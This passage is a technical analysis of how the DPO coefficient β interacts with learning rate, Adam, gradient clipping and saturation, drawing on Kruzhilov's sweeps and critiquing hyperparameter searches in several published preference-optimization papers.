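Saturation shrinks the gradients. Adam could in principle cancel this shrinkage as it cancels a constant factor, but how much it cancels depends on how quickly v adjusts. At the default decay rates, v (0.999) averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps and m (0.9) over about 10. When gradients shrink, m shrinks almost at once while v lags, so the steps shrink too.

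Suppose every gradient keeps its direction but falls to a tenth of its size halfway through a 400-step run. On the last step, Adam's update is still only about 15 percent of its earlier size, because v is close to a plain average over the whole run. If the gradients shrink after many thousands of steps at the old size, the update recovers to 16 percent of its earlier size after another 1,000 steps, 41 percent after 3,000 and 77 percent after 5,000.

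A one-pass DPO run of 477 steps is too short for v to adjust to the shrinking gradients, so saturation slows training much as it would under SGD. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, with a batch size of 16 and six passes, took about 22,890 steps. In a run that long, Adam can restore much of the step size, and pairs whose gradients have become small can keep moving the model. RMSprop in PyTorch adjusts about ten times faster than Adam because its default decay rate of 0.99 averages over about 100 steps.

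Disagreement between batches also shortens the steps, and this effect does not go away with further training. Kingma and Ba observed that near an optimum the average gradient becomes small compared with its fluctuations, which reduces m relative to √v and so shortens the steps. In DPO this happens as βΔ approaches the target set by noisy labels, where the gradients from conflicting labels cancel on average. With a larger β, Δ has to change less to reach that target, so at the same learning rate the slowdown starts earlier.

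### What gradient clipping does

Whether gradient clipping applies depends on β. In the Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback, the initial gradient norm was about 89β. With TRL's defaults of β = 0.1 and a clipping threshold of 1, the norm would be 8.9, and clipping would scale the gradient to about a ninth of its size. At β = 0.01, the norm would be 0.89, and the same threshold would leave the gradient unchanged. For this model, clipping would start to apply at β ≈ 0.011.

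These figures are calculated from a run at β = 1e-6, and the β at which clipping begins depends on the model, the data and the batch size. On HelpSteer3, the same model's initial gradient norm was about 125β, so clipping would begin at β = 0.008. For Mamba-2, with a gradient norm of about 3.4β, it would begin only at β = 0.29. Larger batches usually give smaller gradient norms because the gradients from different pairs partly cancel.

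If clipping cut every gradient to a ninth for the whole run, Adam would cancel that factor as well, but in practice the amount of clipping changes. At β = 0.1, the Qwen gradient can shrink almost ninefold before it falls below the clipping threshold, and until then Adam receives gradients of length 1. Adam's averages therefore don't reflect the early part of saturation, and the slowdown comes later. Clipping also makes every clipped batch contribute equally to m, whereas without clipping a batch with a gradient twice as long contributes twice as much.

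Kruzhilov warns that clipping raises β_crit by making gradients smaller. This hardly matters with a threshold of 1, because a gradient of length 1 spread over 33 million parameters has a typical size of 0.00017 per parameter, about 17,000 times the default ε.

Clipping may also begin partway through a run. In the Qwen run at β = 1e-6, the gradient norm grew from 89β to about 1,300β by the end. The same growth at β = 0.01 would raise the norm from 0.89 to 13, well past the clipping threshold, though saturation at that β would offset some of the growth.

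## Experiments that test the scaling directly

In August 2026 Kruzhilov published experiments that test these scaling rules on four models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Ministral-3B and Mamba-2) and three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 (36,299 training pairs) and a processed version of the Anthropic dialogues (159,700). Every run trained adapters, with a learning rate that warmed up and then decayed along a cosine curve.

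Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight answers from the trained model for each of 256 validation prompts and averaging the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, expressed per token. A KL of 1 per token means that the trained model gives the tokens it writes, on geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model gives them.

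### The size of the first gradients

The first gradient is proportional to β, so its size divided by β should be the same for every β. Kruzhilov checked this with Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 under SGD, using five random seeds for each of β = 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. The average absolute gradient per parameter at the first logged step, divided by β, ranged only from 0.0082 to 0.0084, a difference of about 2 percent. Since the proportionality is exact before DPO training begins, the result mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra.

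Two further runs, measured early in training (steps 100 to 500), gave ratios of 0.0082 at β = 0.0025 and 0.0072 at β = 0.075. Saturation probably explains much of the difference, because at β = 0.075 the average scaled margin had reached about 1 by the end of the first pass and the logistic weights had begun to shrink.

### A sweep of beta under SGD

The largest experiment varied β over 14 values at one learning rate. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 using SGD, with a peak learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 24, for six passes over the data (9,078 steps). Each run's results come from the checkpoint with the lowest validation pair loss, which is a log-loss on the trained model's own preference between the two answers. This loss doesn't include β, so its scale is the same in every run. The table shows results for 11 of the 14 β values, and its last column is β times the average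 margin.

| β | Runs | KL per token | Average margin | Average scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.042 | 16.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.353 | 28.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.0015 | 3 | 0.611 | 73.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 0.833 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 0.994 | 152 | 0.46 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.842 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.540 | 75.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.130 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
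| 0.075 | 2 | 0.066 | 21.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.010 | 12.3 | 3.7 |

As β increases, the KL divergence rises from 0.04 per token to about 1.0 and then falls to 0.01. Random variation between seeds is far too small to produce this shape, with a standard deviation of 0.02 at β = 0.0025 and 0.008 at β = 0.01. The KL divergence is tied at β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003, so the peak lies somewhere around those values. The usual interpretation, that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, holds only for β above the peak. Common settings such as 0.1 are well above it here.

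The average scaled margin rises with each row of the table, even where the model moves less and less. TRL logs this as the "reward margin", so someone comparing the runs by that figure would conclude that the run with β = 0.3 had learned the most.

The one-pair solution derived earlier can be compared with these results without fitting any parameters. The learning rates in each run sum to about 0.91, and the initial length of the batch-averaged ∇Δ is about 250 in Kruzhilov's gradient logs. With these values, the solution gives margins of 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, compared with measured averages of 16 and 28. The runs in the supposed dead zone therefore reached about the margins expected from their small steps, and no noise threshold is needed to explain them.

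Beyond that, the one-pair solution disagrees with the measurements. At β = 0.0025 it gives 68, less than half the measured 152, probably because ∇Δ grows once the model starts to change. At β = 0.01 it gives 162, more than twice the measured 75. It omits disagreement among labels and interference between pairs, both of which could lower the measured average. As a result, it puts the peak at about β = 0.012, roughly four times the measured value.

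Kruzhilov instead fitted the curve from the stopping model, with the tolerance τ and the overall height as free constants. It peaks in the right place, at 0.0029, but is too high at β = 0.01 (94 against a measured 75) and too low at β = 0.3 (7 against a measured 12). Estimating τ from the peak alone gives 0.00060, close to the fitted 0.00064. Kruzhilov points out that both values come from the same sweep, so their agreement only checks internal consistency.

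The margin also predicts the KL divergence only imperfectly. Runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 have nearly the same average margin, 28 and 29, but their KL divergences are 0.35 and 0.13. The two quantities move together near the peak, but Kruzhilov does not propose a general formula linking them.

A stricter test would repeat the sweep at another learning rate and check whether the peak moves as either model predicts. Kruzhilov ran HelpSteer3 at 5e-4, but with only three values of β (0.00005, 0.001 and 0.1), which are too far apart to locate a peak. In runs on the Anthropic dialogues, using Qwen2.5-3B and a learning rate of 1e-3, β = 0.001 ended with a much lower pair loss than β = 0.01, the reverse of the order on HelpSteer3. This hints that a higher learning rate moves the peak towards smaller β, as predicted, but the model and the data changed as well.

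### Pairs of runs with the same product of beta and learning rate

Kruzhilov next compared pairs of runs with different β and η but the same product βη. Under SGD, both runs in a pair should raise the margin equally fast at first, and under the stopping model their losses should later converge. All four comparisons in the table cover six passes. The first number in each cell is for the run with the smaller β.

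| Data and model | β | η | Seeds | Final validation loss | Final KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1e-3 / 5e-4 | 4 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 2e-4 / 1e-4 | 1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 3e-4 / 1e-4 | 1 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 3e-3 / 1e-3 | 1 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.1 / 1.3 |

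The first comparison is the best supported because it used four seeds. Halfway through the first pass, the run with β = 0.02 had the lower validation loss (0.566 against 0.573), consistent with the predicted early lead for the larger β. From the end of that pass on, the two losses never differed by more than about 0.005. The KL divergence of the β = 0.01 run was about three to four times that of the β = 0.02 run throughout.

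The two finished models also performed differently. Kruzhilov tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo and can correct for the judge's preference for long answers. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the corrected win rate was 48.6 percent for β = 0.01 and 62.4 percent for β = 0.02. Without the correction, the gap was 20 points. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, the β = 0.02 model led by only about 1 to 2 points. In this case, the model that had moved further from its reference was worse, but β and η both differ between the runs, so the experiment doesn't show which one is responsible.

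The KL ratio was about 10 on HelpSteer3 and about 6.5 with Ministral-3B. For small movements in a fixed direction, KL grows as the square of the distance, so doubling the margin would multiply KL by four and tripling it would multiply KL by nine. The measured ratios do not follow this rule closely. The HelpSteer3 ratio is especially uncertain because the KL of the β = 0.1 run was small enough for sampling noise to matter. The final estimate of that KL was only 0.008, and one early estimate was −0.003, even though a true KL divergence cannot be negative.

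On the Anthropic dialogues the loss curves did not coincide. After one pass the validation losses were 0.642 for β = 0.005 and 0.671 for β = 0.015. The validation losses look close in the table only because the loss for β = 0.005 fell to 0.634 after the second pass and then rose to 0.661. The training losses also stayed apart, ending at 0.53 and 0.62. Kruzhilov attributes the mismatch to noisy data, large movements away from the reference and the threefold difference in β, which leave the slower run unable to catch up within six passes. That explanation is incomplete because it implies that the larger β should lead early on, but here the smaller β had the lower validation loss. Noisy labels could produce this order, because for a given negative margin a larger β gives a larger loss.

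### Why the loss cannot rank values of beta

A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 give the same βΔ, and so the same loss. The UltraFeedback pair shows that real runs can come close to this. Equal losses at different values of β therefore don't imply equal models, whatever the optimizer.

Ranking runs by DPO loss can also put them in the wrong order. In AdamW runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov trained with the normalized loss and also recorded the ordinary DPO loss on validation data. The run with β = 0.015 had the lowest DPO loss but the highest pair loss, so choosing β by the lowest DPO loss would have selected the run that had learned least. The run with β = 0 was among those that learned most aggressively, but its DPO loss stayed at log 2, because the loss has that value for any model when β = 0.

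Within a single run, however, β is constant, so a change in loss between two checkpoints does reflect a change in the scaled margins. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), one of several projects that also searched over β, describes a recipe that used validation loss to choose the best checkpoint. Loss may still be a poor guide to quality. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found that even at a fixed β, validation loss ranked learning rates inconsistently with benchmark scores.

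The normalized loss does separate the UltraFeedback runs. In a three-pass, single-seed version of the comparison, the final normalized training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02. Their ratio is 1.95, close to the factor of 2 expected when the scaled margins match. The plain margin, the KL divergence and the pair loss without β also allow comparisons between runs. All of them measure how far or in what direction a model has moved, and the AlpacaEval results show that moving further does not always produce a better model.

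### Testing the learning-rate conversion

For SGD, the normalized loss with learning rate βη should reproduce a DPO run with learning rate η. Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 at β = 0.01, using learning rates of 2e-4 for the DPO loss and 2e-6 for the normalized loss. The test used eight matched pairs of runs, one per seed.

| Score | DPO loss | Normalized loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
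| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 54.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 1.4 | 0.63 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 80.1 ± 1.0 | 81.2 ± 0.9 | 0.11 |
| IFEval, single instructions, strict | 86.2 ± 0.7 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 0.08 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. None of the differences was statistically significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. But with eight pairs of scores, the test can easily miss a difference of about one percentage point, and Kruzhilov says the result doesn't establish equivalence. All four IFEval scores were 0.7 to 1.1 points higher with the normalized loss, but they are overlapping measures of the same answers, so they don't count as four separate pieces of evidence.

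The UltraFeedback experiment includes the same comparison at two values of β, with four seeds each. At β = 0.01, the length-corrected win rate was 48.6 percent with the DPO loss and 49.4 percent with the normalized loss. At β = 0.02, the rates were 62.4 and 63.4 percent. The normalized loss scored slightly lower on strict IFEval prompts at both values, by 0.4 and 0.1 points, which makes a real advantage for it on HelpSteer3 less likely.

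The main reason to accept the conversion is still the algebra, by which the two runs take identical steps in exact arithmetic. In the experiments, the runs stayed fairly close despite rounding errors and other numerical differences. The experiments compare two forms of the loss at the same β, so they provide no evidence that raising η can compensate for lowering β. They also don't show that the normalized loss trains better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

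### Runs with AdamW

Under AdamW, learning stalled only at values of β far below those normally used. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six passes with a learning rate of 5e-7, a batch size of 16 and five seeds per setting. At β = 1e-8, 7e-7 and 1e-6, the KL divergence stayed close to zero, while at β = 0.001 the model clearly learned. Doubling the learning rate gave the same result at β = 1e-8, 1e-6 and 0.001.

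The training loss of the stalled runs also stayed near log 2, but this is weak evidence because, at β = 1e-6, even a margin of 1,000 would lower the loss by only 0.0005. The KL divergence does show that these models barely moved.

None of these AdamW runs with Qwen3-4B used a β between 1e-6 and 0.001, so learning could begin to suffer anywhere in that thousandfold range. The estimate of β_crit does not fully explain the stall. It is 6.5e-7 for this model at the start of training, so Adam's first steps at β = 1e-6 should still be about 60 percent of their full size. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the estimate uses the root-mean-square gradient, which on UltraFeedback was about four times the average absolute gradient. A large share of the parameters therefore had smaller gradients and higher thresholds. For a parameter with a quarter of the root-mean-square gradient, the first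 steps would be about 28 percent of their full size, which would slow learning but not stall it completely.

With Mamba-2 on the Anthropic dialogues, the stall was temporary. At β = 1e-5 and a learning rate of 5e-6, the loss stayed at log 2 during the first pass, and the gradient norm was about 0.00003. By the end of training, the norm had risen to 0.2, roughly six thousand times as large. As the gradients grew, ε had less effect and the steps became larger.

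### How far the results extend

The peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep and all four matched pairs come from SGD runs with learning rates between 1e-4 and 3e-3, whereas most practitioners use AdamW with rates hundreds of times smaller. The AdamW runs with the DPO loss show that the optimizer compensates for weak gradients over a wide range, but they don't include a sweep of the usual values of β. For Adam, the analysis that assumes constant gradients predicts that runs with the same ηβ will have the same loss from the first step, and none of the matched pairs tests this.

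Kruzhilov lists larger models and full fine-tuning among the cases still to be checked. Adapters restrict how a model's weights can change, which could alter how ∇Δ grows during training and therefore where the peak lies. Three of the matched pairs also use only one seed each. These limits weaken the estimates of effect size more than the point about comparing losses, which follows from the formula.

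Other authors agree more about small β than about large β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in its practical advice, lists the small-β stall as a common DPO pitfall and explains it by the same factor of β in the gradient. Chai's *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* also associates low β with weak gradients, but holds that high β amplifies the updates and causes excessive drift from the reference model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) similarly treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. Kruzhilov's sweep fits this description only for β up to about 0.0025. From 0.003 to 0.3, every increase in β reduced the KL divergence.

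## Sweeps of beta at a fixed learning rate, and why they can mislead

Many published sweeps of β use an Adam-type optimizer, hold the learning rate fixed and report a benchmark score for each value. The best β in such a sweep may score highest because of its effect on training speed, and another value may do better at a different learning rate. If several training methods are tested with the same set of values, those values may suit one method better than the others.

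### How the best beta shifts with the learning rate

Under SGD, as the earlier example showed, a fixed-rate sweep can reverse the order in which β restrains the model. Adam largely restores that order, but the best β still depends on the learning rate. Consider one pair trained for 477 steps, the length of one pass over UltraFeedback at a batch size of 128. If Adam's √v stays constant, each step is proportional to the pair's logistic weight, and the scaled margin u follows

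u + e^u − 1 = 2cβt

where c is the margin gained in the first step and t is the number of steps. The table compares a learning rate at which c = 0.1 with one ten times higher.

| β | Final margin, lower rate | Final margin, higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42 | 213 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 45 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

Suppose the model gives its best answers when the margin is about 45. The best value is then β = 0.01 in the sweep at the lower learning rate and β = 0.1 in the sweep at the higher one. Someone who ran only one sweep could easily mistake its best β for a property of the preference data. The best models from the two sweeps would still differ, because β also changes which pairs in a batch the model learns from.

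### One set of values for three losses

In January 2024, Hugging Face published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable). It ran each algorithm in several hyperparameter configurations. The code's accompanying page, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists two set-ups, one training a supervised version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback and the other training OpenHermes-2.5 on OpenOrca data. Hugging Face's collection *comparing dpo with ipo and kto* contains the models from the OpenHermes set-up, which started from a chat model with 7 billion parameters.

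DPO, IPO and KTO all have a coefficient called β, but it affects their gradients differently at the start of training, so trying the same values in each can mislead. The slope with respect to the margin, as derived earlier, is −β/2 for DPO and −1/β for IPO. KTO scores a desirable answer by σ(β(r − z)), where r is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's and z is a baseline that estimates the KL divergence. Both r and z start at zero, where the slope with respect to r has size β/4.

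| β | DPO, starting slope | KTO, starting slope | IPO, starting slope | IPO ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

Under SGD, raising β from 0.01 to 1 makes DPO's first step 100 times larger and IPO's 100 times smaller, so a single learning rate is unlikely to suit both methods across that range.

Adam cancels these constant starting factors, so all three methods begin with steps of similar size. Gradient clipping does not change this, but it affects IPO far more than DPO. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1, we estimated earlier that the first DPO gradient has length 8.9, which implies a length of about 1,780 for IPO. A clipping threshold of 1 would therefore shrink the gradient of nearly every IPO batch to length 1 before Adam uses it, however close the batch's margins were to their target.

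Even with Adam, DPO and IPO stop increasing the margin at different points. At β = 0.1 and a margin gain of 0.1 per step, a DPO pair needs 300 steps to come close to saturation. IPO reaches its target, a margin of exactly 5, in 50 steps and pulls the margin back if it overshoots. KTO's gradient fades both for answers the model badly misjudges and for those it judges very well, whereas DPO gives its largest weights to badly misjudged pairs.

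The same β therefore restrains the three methods to different degrees. Choosing the best β for each method corrects for much of this, provided the tested range contains each method's optimum, but a shared learning rate can still favour one method.

### When the best beta depends on the data

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined whether the best β depends on how different the paired answers are. They trained Pythia models for one pass over two versions of the Anthropic dialogues. In the original version, which they call low-gap, the two answers are fairly similar. For the high-gap version, they replaced each rejected answer with one written by a Pythia model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' replies with the dataset's preferred answers.

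On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent, while on the high-gap data a larger β tended to raise the win rate. Wu and colleagues argue that pairs of similar answers are informative and warrant the large updates a small β allows, but that a small β also makes the model overfit pairs that are easy to tell apart.

The experiment used Adam with a default learning rate of 5e-7, and the paper describes no separate tuning for each β or dataset. Training speed could therefore explain part of the result. Pairs that are easy to tell apart probably produce gradients that point in similar directions, so their margins would grow faster at the same learning rate. A lower rate might then have helped on the high-gap data as much as a larger β did. The experiment does show that, at 5e-7, a β that works well on one dataset can do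 poorly on another.

Their method raises β for batches whose average scaled margin is above a running average and lowers it for batches below. It also filters out unusual pairs. Adjusting β alone raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 51.5 to 55.2 percent, and adding the filter raised it to 57.1 percent. Because the method compares each batch's margin with a running average, β should stay near its base value on average, so a generally higher or lower β probably doesn't explain the gain.

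### Winners at the edge of the range

Chai's DualLoop-DPO adjusts β during training. To choose a fixed-β baseline for it, Chai compared values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on 50 prompts. Every run trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, for 120 steps at a learning rate of 5e-6 and with one random seed. The best value was 0.2, the highest tested, so an even higher β might have done better.

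DualLoop-DPO starts from a base β of 0.1 and multiplies it by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the batch. When H exceeds 0.25, β is larger than any value allowed for the baseline. Judge models preferred the method's answers to the baseline's in 86 percent of comparisons. That result could come from adjusting β, from using a larger β, or from different training speeds.

The win rates are also hard to reconcile. In the first comparison, the baseline beat the untrained model 92 percent of the time with one judge and 84 percent with the other. If DualLoop-DPO beats that baseline 86 percent of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model it should beat the untrained model about 98 percent of the time, but Chai measured 87 percent. The two comparisons used different prompts, and judges may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the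 size of the gain.

In a much wider sweep, the best beta was also at the edge of the tested range. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, tested whether a model can learn from arithmetic questions that it already answers correctly every time. They had Qwen3-1.7B-Base judge pairs of its own correct solutions, then used the judgments as preference data for DPO. In the table, pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt at harder questions, and pass@8 is the share of those questions the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

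| β | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10.63 | 51.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.06 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 6.50 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 38 |
| 2 | 12.81 | 52 |
| 5 | 13.56 | 53 |

Every run used a learning rate of 5e-6 and lasted four epochs. Hiss and colleagues also searched over batch sizes from 2 to 16 but do not list the batch size for each β, so it may have differed between β values.

Hiss and colleagues found that DPO halved the model's accuracy at β = 0.1. They attribute the need for a large β to noise in the model's judgments of its own answers, which is plausible because those judgments agreed only weakly with a stronger judge's. But the high-β runs may have done better mainly because they changed the model less. They trained with AdamW, under which a β of 5 brings a pair close to saturation at a margin of only 0.6, compared with 30 at β = 0.1.

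Lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier at β = 0.1 would test this. The learning rate of 5e-6 was the lowest that Hiss and colleagues considered for any method, so the best configuration lies at the edge of both the β and learning-rate ranges. In the same setting, DPO came third behind supervised fine-tuning at 14.62 percent and a ranking-based method at 18.75 percent. This ranking holds for the settings tested, and a lower learning rate might narrow the gap.

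The improvement from β = 0.1 to β = 5 is far too large to be sampling noise. The difference between β = 2 and β = 5 could be noise, since it amounts to 12 correct answers out of 1,600 (200 questions with eight attempts at each).

### Tuning one setting after the other

A sequential search varies both settings, but only one at a time. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) first tried seven values of β, from 0.005 to 1, at a learning rate of 6e-7. They then tried four other learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-6, with the two best configurations. (According to their main text, they carried forward only the best value.) The best settings for ordinary DPO were as follows.

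| Starting model | Best β | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, base | 0.005 | 1e-6 |
| Llama3.2-3B, instruct | 0.05 | 6e-7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.005 | 8e-7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.01 | 5e-7 |

Both base models did best at the smallest β tested. For Llama, the best learning rate was also the highest tested. A smaller β and a higher learning rate both let the model move further from its starting point, so the best setting may lie outside the range searched.

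In three of the four cases, Pan and colleagues changed the learning rate in the second stage but did not then search over β again. Skipping that search matters most when β is small. In the one-pair example with c = 0.1 at the original rate, a margin of 45 requires β ≈ 0.005. Raising the learning rate from 6e-7 to 1e-6 increases the required β to about 0.037. At small β the pair is far from saturation, so the learning rate largely determines the margin, and β has to change a great deal to offset a modest change in the rate.

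In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) searched in the opposite order. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. With β = 0.2, they tried learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5 and 2e-5, and the lowest did best. They then held the rate at 5e-6 and compared β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy ranged only from 89.69 to 89.75 percent.

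That range corresponds to about 24 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, and each setting had only one run, so the sweep gives almost no reason to prefer one β over another. It also doesn't show whether a rate below 5e-6 would be better, or whether β would matter more there. Small differences are similarly hard to interpret on chat benchmarks such as MT-Bench, in which a language model scores conversations. Discussing the Zephyr team's search in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that people often regard MT-Bench differences of that size as noise.

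A third design varies β and the learning rate one at a time around a common centre. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models that judge whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with it. For Ministral-8B, they varied β at a learning rate of 2e-5 and the learning rate at β = 0.1.

| β at 2e-5 | Accuracy (%) | Learning rate at β = 0.1 | Accuracy (%) |
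|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.1 | 5e-6 | 70.5 |
| 0.05 | 71.8 | 2e-5 | 73.7 |
| 0.1 | 73.7 | 5e-5 | 72.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 1e-4 | 69.4 |

Both of the best values lie inside the ranges tested, which is better evidence than a best value at the boundary. However, the accuracies come from a single seed and 373 test pairs, and β = 0.1 beats β = 0.2 by only three of those pairs. The headline score on this benchmark uses the same test pairs, which may make the chosen settings look slightly better than they are.

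Franzone and colleagues attribute the drop at β = 0.01 to the model forgetting how to follow instructions. If it forgot because it moved too far from the reference model, a lower learning rate should recover some of the accuracy. They did not test β = 0.01 at a learning rate of 5e-6, so it is unclear from their results whether it would. It is also unclear whether β = 0.2 would overtake β = 0.1 at 5e-5.

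### Whether a larger beta is more aggressive or more conservative

Researchers disagree about whether a larger β makes training more aggressive or more conservative. Feng and Yang, like Chai, blame large values for "overly aggressive updates", while Wu and colleagues associate aggressive updates with low values. Pan and colleagues treat a large β as a strong constraint, and the *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* page in the documentation for Thinking Machines' training service describes a higher β as more conservative.

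At a given margin Δ, the size of a pair's gradient is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), which increases with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases above that point. With a margin of 10, raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 increases this factor from 0.019 to 0.027, but raising it further to 0.5 cuts it to 0.003. Under SGD, a larger β is therefore more aggressive early in training or in a run that hardly saturates, and more conservative once saturation outweighs the direct effect of β.

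When β stays constant during a run, Adam cancels the factor of β in front of the DPO gradient, so a larger β is better read as conservative about how far the model moves. It can still look aggressive in the training logs, where the loss falls faster even when the margin, before scaling by β, does not grow faster.

Feng and Yang used AdamW with a constant β, so the size of the gradient does not support their explanation. Their loss, as printed, also has no reference model. If their code follows that formula, setting β = 1 gives the usual supervised loss for two-way classification. Lowering β to 0.2 then requires margins five times as large for the same predicted probability, so in their experiment the model would have to move further with a smaller β.

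Adam does not cancel the front factor when β changes from batch to batch. Apart from the effect of saturation, a batch with twice the β contributes twice as much to Adam's average gradient. This complicates the method of Wu and colleagues, who lower β for batches with small margins to learn from them more assertively. For example, with a base β of 0.1, a running average scaled margin of 1 and an adjustment strength of 0.6 (within the range that worked well in their tests), the method lowers β to 0.04 for a batch with a margin of zero. The gradient factor falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so the batch has less influence on that step.

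For a batch with a scaled margin of 2, the method raises β to 0.16 and the factor falls from 0.012 to 0.006, which matches the intention to be cautious. The gains that Wu and colleagues measured may be real, but their explanation fits only the batches with large margins. The lower β lets the model keep learning from small-margin pairs for longer, but only while the method keeps β low.

Chai's controller relies on both readings of β. It raises β on uncertain batches to enforce larger margins, and it raises the base β to restrain the model whenever the KL divergence exceeds its target. Early in a run, when scaled margins are small, raising the base β may strengthen the gradients and push the model further from the reference model. Chai does not name the optimizer. An Adam-type optimizer would offset some of this effect, but in a run of only 120 steps its average of squared gradients would adjust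 too slowly to cancel it completely.

### What a fixed-rate sweep can establish

A sweep at one learning rate finds the best β among those tested for that rate, apart from noise. Someone who has already chosen the model, data, schedule and learning rate may need nothing more. In the set-up of Hiss and colleagues, a β of 2 or 5 was clearly better than 0.1, whatever the reason. The result misleads when someone uses the winning β at another learning rate or treats it as a measure of how much restraint the preferences require.

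Sequential searches also need far fewer runs than testing every combination. Pan and colleagues' procedure needs 7 runs for β and 8 for the learning rate, 15 in all, whereas a full grid of their seven β values and five learning rates would need 35. With three seeds per configuration, the totals would be 45 and 105.

Sweeping β at one learning rate does little harm when the best β hardly depends on the rate. In the one-pair example at the higher learning rate, where saturation limits the margin, increasing the rate by two thirds moves the β that gives a margin of 45 only from 0.10 to about 0.115, which is too small a change for most searches to detect. At the lower rate, the same increase changes the best β by a factor of seven, and tuning each setting only once can miss the change. Searching over β again after changing the learning rate would reveal it but requires a few more runs.

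## Grids that vary beta and the learning rate together

A grid repeats the β sweep at each of several learning rates, so it can show directly whether the best β changes with the learning rate.

### A complete grid from molecular design

In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit molecules written as text strings, aiming to improve properties such as drug-likeness while keeping most of the original structure. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on pairs of better and worse molecules, with four learning rates and three values of β.

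The table gives results for the paper's hardest task, which involves four properties at once. The first number in each cell is the average relative improvement in those properties, and the second is the similarity between the edited molecule and its source. Before DPO, the model scored 3.27 and 0.52.

| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 8.32 / 0.27 | 7.02 / 0.32 | 6.63 / 0.34 |
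| 5e-6 | 6.42 / 0.35 | 5.85 / 0.39 | 5.45 / 0.39 |
| 1e-6 | 3.89 / 0.47 | 3.75 / 0.48 | 3.67 / 0.48 |
| 5e-7 | 3.63 / 0.49 | 3.49 / 0.49 | 3.58 / 0.49 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the improvement by 1.69 at the highest learning rate, but by only 0.05 at the lowest. The model trained with β = 0.5 at 1e-5 closely resembles the one trained with β = 0.1 at 5e-6. To get a similarity of about 0.35, one would therefore choose β = 0.5 at the higher rate and β = 0.1 at the lower one. These two settings also give similar results on the other four tasks.

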